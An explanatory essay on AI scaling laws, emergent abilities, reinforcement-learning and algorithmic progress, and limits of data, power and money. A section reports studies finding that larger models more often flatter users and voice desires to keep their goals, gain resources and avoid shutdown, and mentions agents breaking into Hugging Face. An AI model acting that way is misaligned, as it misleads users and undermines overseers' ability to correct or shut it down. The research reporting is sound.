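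*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because several different words could often come next. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from limited training data. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

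For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.247, or about 1.94. Multiplying both size and data by ten takes about a hundred times the compute. The two terms then fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.81. The part of the loss that scaling can remove halves, from 0.247 to 0.124.

The typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 14% to 16%, and the most it could ever reach is about 18%. A further hundredfold increase would halve the remaining excess loss again, so each hundredfold increase brings half as much improvement as the last. How much these shrinking improvements matter depends on whether Branwen was right that the last small gains require the hardest learning.

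The constants needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted these points badly for two reasons. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset, and their fitting program had stopped too early, as one of their paper's lead authors later confirmed. The original margins of error were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

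| | Original fit, 70 billion parameters | Original fit, ten times both | Re-fit, 70 billion parameters | Re-fit, ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that always remains (*E*) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.937 | 1.814 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

The re-fit uses *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants imply about 70. The basic pattern also holds in the re-fit, where a hundredfold increase in compute still removes more than half of the reducible loss. But the original fit predicts a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, slightly below the re-fit's lower limit for any model. The two fits describe the same experiments and differ by less than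 0.04 for a model of Chinchilla's size, but the difference doubles at ten times the size and data.

### How far the curves reach

The largest model behind Hoffmann's formula had 16 billion parameters, so a prediction for 700 billion goes about 44 times beyond the evidence in size alone. Chinchilla was a successful extrapolation, but a shorter one. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that their results curved slightly where the theory has a straight line, so the smallest, middle and largest runs led to different predictions, but they left this curve out of their formula. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about how to train the models and fit the curve can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their results.

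Kaplan and colleagues had already found that their laws must fail somewhere, because far enough along the curves, the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. The curves cross at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance around there, and thought this point was still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 came within a factor of three of it the same year, and GPT-4, if outside estimates are right, went more than twenty times past it. The conflict arose because the amount of data Kaplan recommended grew so slowly with compute, so Hoffmann's correction should remove most of it. The apparent limit of scaling was therefore largely the result of a mistake about how to scale, and the same may or may not be true of present limits.

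A more basic problem with using these curves as evidence about AGI is that the loss doesn't measure intelligence. Chinchilla scored 0.667 bits per byte on a large sample of web pages, where a byte is one character in ordinary English. Branwen's rough figure for people is 0.7. The comparison is loose because the figure for people comes from different text, but it suggests that Chinchilla already predicted text about as well as a person does. Yet Chinchilla got about a third of the MMLU questions wrong. Even a perfect prediction of the loss therefore wouldn't show when a model will be able to do a scientist's job.

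### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability. They compared this to an economy, whose smooth growth does not reveal the particular inventions behind it.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such changes. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

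In one of their cases, more scale at least partly solved a problem for which knowledgeable researchers had proposed a new design. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, and its score rose well above chance when Google increased its size from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion. This is only one case, though, and beating chance is a weak standard.

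Some techniques are emergent in the same sense. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers helped only in models that had used about 10²³ FLOP or more. In one experiment, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved one with 68 billion. Researchers who test an idea on small models can therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. It can also be hard to separate scaling from ideas, because writing out the reasoning was a new idea that became useful only with scale. The thresholds aren't fixed, however, since another team soon got smaller models to follow instructions too.

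In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the sudden jumps come from how researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to give an answer of *k* digits and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the digits are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx p^{k}$$

If an answer has five digits, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 17% of the time, and at 90%, 59% of the time. Steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden new ability because the test gives no credit for nearly right answers.

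Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong digits and found that performance improved smoothly with scale instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

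The choice of score explains many of the reported jumps in ability, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a Chinese exam during training, using the probability they gave to the right answer, a score that gives partial credit. Performance still stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models that differed only in their random starting point, and the results on an addition task fell into two clusters, even on a continuous score. If this also happens in large models, which is unproven, two otherwise identical training runs could end with different abilities, and averaging their scores would hide the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research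 on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score accounts for only some reported jumps, and leaves open which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues link their subject to the fear that a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning, but their result is only partly reassuring because many dangerous acts either succeed completely or fail. In a hypothetical break-in to a computer network that needs twenty steps in a row to succeed, a model that manages each step 80% of the time succeeds about 1% of the time, and one that manages each step 95% of the time succeeds about 36% of the time. Smooth improvement on single steps can therefore cause a real jump in harm. The result suggests that testers who measure single steps would notice the trend long before the whole attack worked, but they would need to know beforehand which steps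 to measure.

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Scaling laws predict abilities less well than they predict the loss, though they ought to predict abilities if these mostly improve smoothly under the right score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

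One reason, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is that some tasks improve steadily with scale, others stop improving and a few get worse, so no single type of curve fits them all. The paper instead trains a neural network on the learning curves of openly available models to forecast accuracy. Over 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that weren't in its training data.

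Other researchers have had success under narrower conditions. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate predictions across three orders of magnitude of training compute, though only for versions of two fairly small models from Meta's Llama 2 family. Predictions across different developers' models are harder because training after pretraining also affects performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training a model to follow instructions or suit people's preferences can change its scores substantially without changing its pretraining compute.

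An average error of two or three points is good enough for planning a product. It is less useful for safety, where people want to know whether the next model will be able to do one particular task, such as help with a biological weapon, and that task may not follow the usual trend.

### Reinforcement learning levels off

Since late 2024, developers have put more and more compute into reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a computer can check. There were no established scaling laws for this, partly because companies did not publish their training curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the first large open study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). They mostly trained one model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it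 on a thousand others that they had kept out of training.

The proportion of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve. In slightly changed notation, the formula is:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

*R(C)* is the proportion solved after *C* units of compute, $R_0$ is the proportion at the start, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the model approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. If *s* is 1, ten times more compute takes a model at the midpoint from 50% of the possible gain to 91%, and another factor of ten takes it only to 99%.

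Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half followed the forecast closely. The ceiling differed between methods. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61%, and changing the formula that turns rewards into corrections also raised it. Other well-known tricks only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose by early results would have picked the wrong one.

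Both sides of the scaling argument can cite this result. As sceptics would expect, a known method hit a ceiling when given more compute, and a set of technical improvements got past it. But Khatri and colleagues built their best recipe from existing techniques, and a larger starting model also helped. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include these results, a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of problems. Any score that can't exceed 100% must level off eventually, so the shape of the curve doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general is reaching its limit.

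### Ord's price list for further gains

The other new use of compute is letting a model think for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares its returns with those of reinforcement learning, using charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. The second slope is roughly half the first, so reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute. The later chart for o3 fits this: its score rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

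Ord then estimates what it would take to match a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he estimates took 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that the same gain takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Doubling the number of factors of ten, from three to six, gives 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Scaling up reinforcement learning still seemed cheap at first because developers started with so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In November 2025 Ord expected at most one or two more jumps before the cheap gains ran out. That would leave test-time compute, which developers pay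 for every time someone uses the model. He also thinks this compute mostly gives a model more time and doesn't make it more intelligent.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking often gives more for the money than further reinforcement learning, and that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use long chains of reasoning. But it points out that models couldn't do some tasks with any amount of thinking until developers had done more reinforcement learning. On those tasks, the two kinds of compute aren't interchangeable, so an exchange rate between them means little.

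Epoch's strongest objection is that Ord estimated the slope from a few data points from one company's early models, and better methods can change the result a great deal. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, though at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. Doubling the slope would halve the number of factors of ten in Ord's estimates, so his 10,000 would become 100 and his million would become 1,000. His figures are best read as estimates of the compute needed to scale the methods of 2024 and 2025 without improving them. On that reading, they support the sceptics' view of strict scaling but provide little evidence about scaling in the broad sense, where methods improve all the time. Ord also treats pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate, whereas Khatri's results suggest that a better starting model makes reinforcement learning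 more productive.

The cost of using the models is falling too. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, although it warns that small, cheap models may do better on tests than in real work. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. A dangerous new ability would then be available at first only to a few rich organisations and spread within a couple of years, which would give everyone else some warning, but not much.

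### Whether unwanted traits grow with size

Unlike these curves, a smaller group of experiments measures how a model behaves when it has a choice, by testing whether larger models show more or less of some unwanted trait.

The best-known early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in 2022. They used language models to write large numbers of test questions, then tested models of different sizes on them. Larger models more often repeated a user's opinions back to them, and more often gave answers expressing a desire to gain resources and keep their current goals. After extra training on human feedback, models' answers expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown.

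These results from trained models fit the older theoretical argument about instrumental convergence. But a language model can generate statements about wanting to survive because such statements are common in its training text, especially in stories about AI, and a bigger model reproduces that text more faithfully. The flattery is harder to dismiss because telling users what they want to hear is itself the unwanted behaviour, not just a description of it.

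Other traits improve with size, or change direction. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out popular falsehoods. In results collected by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, partly because the test's designers had picked questions that it got wrong, but the largest Gopher model scored more than 20% above chance. GPT-4 likewise reversed a downward trend on the test about sensible bets. A trend in an unwanted trait across three or four sizes of one model is therefore weak evidence about the next generation, whether the trend is reassuring or alarming.

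Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at a different aspect of failure. The classic case for danger supposes that a very capable system pursues the wrong goal consistently. A system could also fail by acting erratically, without any goal at all. To tell the two apart, they gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the error into bias, which is the part that stays the same each time, and variance, which is the part that changes at random:

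$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias} + \text{variance}}$$

Both terms here are parts of the total error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an incoherence of 0, because its error is entirely systematic. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is also off by 10 every time, but its incoherence is 1, because its answers average 100.

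In all the tasks and leading models tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and the researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to eliminate incoherence. If this pattern continues, failures of very capable systems on long tasks may look more like accidents than determined attempts to take control. Ethan Perez also co-wrote this paper, so the more alarming and the more reassuring results come partly from the same researcher.

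Incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that is random, but danger depends on the amount of error. If the model that always answered 110 starts to answer 100 or 120 at random, its incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5, but its systematic error stays the same. Incoherence also measures how randomly models fail at a set task, which is different from succeeding at something nobody wanted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were coherent enough to do harm, and this measure would not have predicted the break-in.

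## Records of where progress came from and how long inputs can grow

Training experiments hold the method fixed and change only the scale, but the developers of the chatbots that alarmed Hinton and Bengio added compute and improved their methods at the same time. To work out how much each contributed, researchers have to study the records of existing models. The more compute contributed, the more future progress depends on how long companies can keep buying more of it, rather than on people continuing to find new methods.

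### Dividing the credit

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each one's size, training data, publication date and score at predicting two standard collections of text. They began with Hoffmann's scaling law and let a model's parameters *N* and data *D* count for more the later someone published it:

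$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here *Y* is the year of publication and $Y_0$ is a starting year. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the fit attributes the difference to better methods, and *a* and *b* measure the rate of that improvement. Ho's team found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which means methods became nearly three times as efficient each year.

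Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 this compounds to a factor of about 22,000, while the compute that developers actually used grew about a millionfold. The two factors multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is in logarithms:

$$\text{compute's share} = \frac{\ln g_C}{\ln g_C + \ln g_A}$$

In this formula $g_C$ is the factor by which compute grew and $g_A$ is the factor by which methods improved. A millionfold growth in compute and a 22,000-fold improvement in methods give compute a share of 13.8/(13.8 + 10.0), or 58%. The formula also works for annual rates. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, compute's share is ln 5/(ln 5 + ln 3), or about 59%.

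The 22,000-fold saving comes from compounding an uncertain rate, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed a saving that large. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and bigger budgets together, so their effects are hard to separate in the fit. Ho later reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and accepted Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 model assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. That assumption is plainly false, and the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

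### Newer and higher estimates

Another approach uses test scores, which are closer to what people care about than text prediction is. But most tests become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, so that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores about 50% on it. Because the tests overlap in which models took them, old models can be compared with new ones that never took the same test. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Capabilities Index.

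The team estimated compute's contribution on this scale from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained in different sizes by the same recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the leading models of all developers, the part of capability that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 units a year. Improvements in methods therefore added as much capability each year as multiplying compute by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

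The estimate of 6 has a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama slopes, because the less a family gained from compute, the more of the overall progress the calculation attributes to methods. Two of the families imply improvements of about 4-fold and 5-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher figure. It measures how quickly the least training compute needed to match a score falls after some model has first reached that score. Between 2023 and 2025, that compute fell about 16-fold a year by the median across scores, or 60-fold by a weighted average. A critic who replied to Scher's full version of the post noted that the detailed results included annual rates as low as 1.2 and as high as 19,000, a sign that the method is unstable. When Scher excluded two models that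 the critic considered wasteful, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

Developers can catch up with the leading AI models more easily than they can build better ones. One way is distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. Epoch AI reports that one early distilled model kept 97% of the original's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. But a distilled model needs a stronger one to learn from, so developers cannot easily use distillation to surpass the best existing models.

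| Estimate of how fast methods improve | Factor per year | Compute's share if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2025), low end | 1 | 100% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), central | 6 | 47% |
| MIRI, median, catching up only | 16 | 37% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), high end | 50 | 29% |

The MIRI row answers a different question and is included to show how much the choice of question matters. Even estimates that agree can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes three similar published halving times, of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that two of them concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one.

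The catch-up rate may be the more important of the two for danger, because it determines how soon a harmful ability spreads beyond the laboratory that first reached it. Suppose an ability first requires 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the requirement falls below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 25 months. At 16-fold a year this takes ten months, and at 60-fold less than seven.

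### When an idea pays off only at scale

All these percentages are based on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small transformers and removing recent improvements, such as better optimisers and ways of encoding word order. Most of these improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design, which reads text one token at a time, they made the model 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

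That is far from 22,000. Gundlach's team favours the explanation that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale. The advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, and the team's curves extrapolate to about 77-fold at the compute of 2017. Extending the curves to typical 2023 compute budgets gives a total improvement of 3,360-fold. This is roughly the product of a 352-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from Hoffmann's correction to the balance of model size and data, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total.

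When a design saves more at larger scale, its share of the credit for progress depends on the order of the calculation. In an invented example, a new design saves a factor of 10 at small scale and 350 at large scale, and developers adopt it while increasing compute a millionfold, for a combined gain of 350 million. If the design is counted first, it is credited with a factor of 10, or 12% of the total on a log scale. If compute is counted first, the design is credited with 350, or 30%. Neither order is the right one. Ho and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2024 and averaged over the possible orders, a game theory method called Shapley values, which would give 21% here. On their data, it assigned 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling and the rest to methods. The average is fair in a formal sense, but it does not show what would have happened without one of the inputs.

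The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, all built the same way with one standard efficiency improvement. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to a plain transformer, because the one improvement always doubles efficiency. Some of the progress that earlier studies attributed to many new ideas may therefore have come from a single 2017 idea, the transformer, whose benefit grew as compute budgets increased.

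People who favour scaling can take this as support, since it leaves less of the progress to be explained by later ideas. Sceptics can reply that scaling the designs of 2016 would have got the same results only with hundreds of times as much compute. But the evidence has a serious weakness, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation to 2023 goes roughly 100,000 times beyond the compute they used. Ho called such an extrapolation heroic but still gave the idea of scale-dependence a good deal of weight.

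Better data is the other possible source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Doing both gave only about a 15-fold gain, so here too the separate gains do not simply multiply. In 2019 the standard public collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 developers were filtering most of the web with classifiers that predict which pages will improve a model.

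Small models probably benefit most from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so the ratio may be different for frontier models. Patel and Han also think the main value of better designs was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot detect. If data explains much of the progress, neither camp has described it well, because filtering the web improves the data rather than just adding more, but is closer to patient engineering than to the scientific breakthroughs that sceptics say are missing.

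### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 come close to a natural experiment. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. GPT-5 followed that August, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer.

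On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. By the Llama slope, ten times more compute should add 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. GPT-4.5 gained 0.49, so compute alone could account for about four-fifths of the gain. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, reached a similar conclusion by extrapolating from Meta's eight Llama 3 models, and found GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. (The two calculations aren't independent, as both rely on Llama.)

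GPT-4.5 still disappointed people, and the same numbers suggest why. It came out nearly two years after GPT-4, so at 0.297 units a year, better methods should have added more than half a unit on top of the gain from compute, but they seem to have added about a tenth of a unit. Strict scaling produced roughly the predicted gain. GPT-4.5 lacked the training in long reasoning that other leading models were getting by then.

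Six months later, GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the stage after pretraining and includes reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 were all built on the same base model, GPT-4o. If that is correct, OpenAI raised one base model's score from 1.77 to 2.65 without repeating its pretraining. Based on the Llama slope, that gain of 0.88 would otherwise have taken nearly 200 times more compute.

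This is strong evidence against the idea that progress requires ever larger pretraining runs. It is weaker evidence against scaling in the broad sense, because reinforcement learning used a growing amount of compute, and GPT-5 gets its score by reasoning at length when it is used. Developing the new methods also took compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A comparison of final training runs leaves all of this out, so it overstates how much of GPT-5's progress came from ideas rather than compute.

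### A faster trend since 2024

Ho and colleagues also used the combined scale to estimate when progress sped up. They fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of leading models, and the best fit has the lines meeting in April 2024. The top scores rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards. METR's time horizons show a similar change during 2024, when their doubling time fell from about seven months to four.

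Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the acceleration, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was one. But OpenAI released the first of them, an early version of o1, in September 2024, five months after the bend. Something else, such as better data, may have started the acceleration. Alternatively, the date of the bend may be imprecise, since there are few leading models to fit and a steep rise late in the series can make the bend appear earlier. The scores of individual models support the reasoning explanation. The best score rose only from 1.60 to 1.67 in the year after GPT-4, and to 1.81 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It then rose to 2.28 with o1, an increase that makes up more than half of the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

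The acceleration could also be due to chance. When Ho's team ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The agreement with METR's results makes chance a less likely explanation, although both series contain many of the same models.

If the acceleration is real, it began around the time returns to pretraining were supposedly falling. That would count against the view that AI progress depends on a single technique with diminishing returns. It would also be a reason to trust simple extrapolation less, because extending the trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress.

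### How long text, power and money can last

Compute can keep contributing roughly half of progress only while it keeps growing, and growth of fivefold a year will reach physical limits fairly soon. The supply of public text may run out first. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

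How soon that happens depends heavily on how many tokens developers use per parameter. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4. But developers now exceed that ratio, by a factor of up to 100 according to Patel and Han. At 100 times the ratio, the same text supports only 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 13 times the GPT-4 estimate. Developers can use more compute on the same text by building larger models again, but those models cost more to run each time someone uses them.

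They can also generate data, either by having models write text or by letting them practise on tasks with checkable answers. This synthetic data is already widely used, but whether it can replace new human text is an open question. Patel and Han did not test this. They warn that if it can't, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a harder version of the problem, in which AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow rapid automation of the economy but not stop it.

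Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. Such a run would draw the 6 gigawatts mentioned earlier. By the 20-token rule, it would need about 800 trillion tokens, well over twice the stock of public text, so the projection assumes that developers find data elsewhere.

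Spending looks like the least sustainable part of the present trend. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown a little over fourfold a year since 2023. Four more years at that rate would bring its annual spending to about $13 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's economic output. Anthropic started small and has been catching up, so its spending has grown faster than the industry's as a whole, and cheaper chips let compute grow faster than spending. Even so, no company can sustain this rate of spending growth into the 2030s unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

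A slowdown in compute growth would delay forecast milestones by years rather than decades. On the 2025 scale, fivefold annual growth in compute contributes 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year, and better methods contribute 0.30. The total, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured directly. The table shows how long a milestone five years away on this trend would take if compute grew more slowly.

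| Growth in compute per year | Progress in methods | Capability gained per year | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | As now | 0.57 | 5 years |
| Twofold | As now | 0.41 | about 7 years |
| None | As now | 0.30 | about 9½ years |
| Twofold | Half as fast | 0.26 | nearly 11 years |

The last row matters because methods probably would not keep improving at the same pace. If the best ideas bring large gains only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a shortage of compute also reduces the gains from ideas and makes new ones harder to recognise. But methods could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and at the top of that range the slowdown would be barely noticeable.

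### Compute that produces ideas

Progress could continue, or even accelerate, with a fixed stock of chips if AI systems can do AI research, because companies could then turn compute into new methods. Christiano and Kokotajlo fear this mechanism, which would remove much of the difference between scaling and having ideas.

Speeding up research once is not enough to start a runaway process. What matters is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* all the research effort that has gone into it so far, and suppose that

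$$A = R^{\,r}$$

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research, so doubling the cumulative effort *R* multiplies software efficiency *A* by $2^r$. Suppose also that AI does all the research. The effort per month is then proportional to *A*, because more efficient software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of *R* needs twice as much work as the last but proceeds at $2^r$ times the speed, so it takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, and progress keeps slowing. If *r* is 1.5, each takes 29% less time, and the formula predicts infinite efficiency within a finite time. In practice, some other limit would take over first.

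Published estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Ho identifies two corrections, one raising *r* and the other lowering it. Some of the estimates assume that methods improve threefold a year, but his best guess is now nearer tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50. Since ln 10 is about twice ln 3, that alone would roughly double *r*. But the estimates also count as research progress some gains that came from applying an old idea at a larger scale, and those gains stop if the supply of chips stops growing. With invented numbers, an *r* of 0.8 would rise to about 1.7 after the first correction, then fall back to about 0.8 if half of the measured gain came from scale. Whether a self-sustaining loop is possible could therefore depend on how much of the gain came from scale, which the historical studies have not established.

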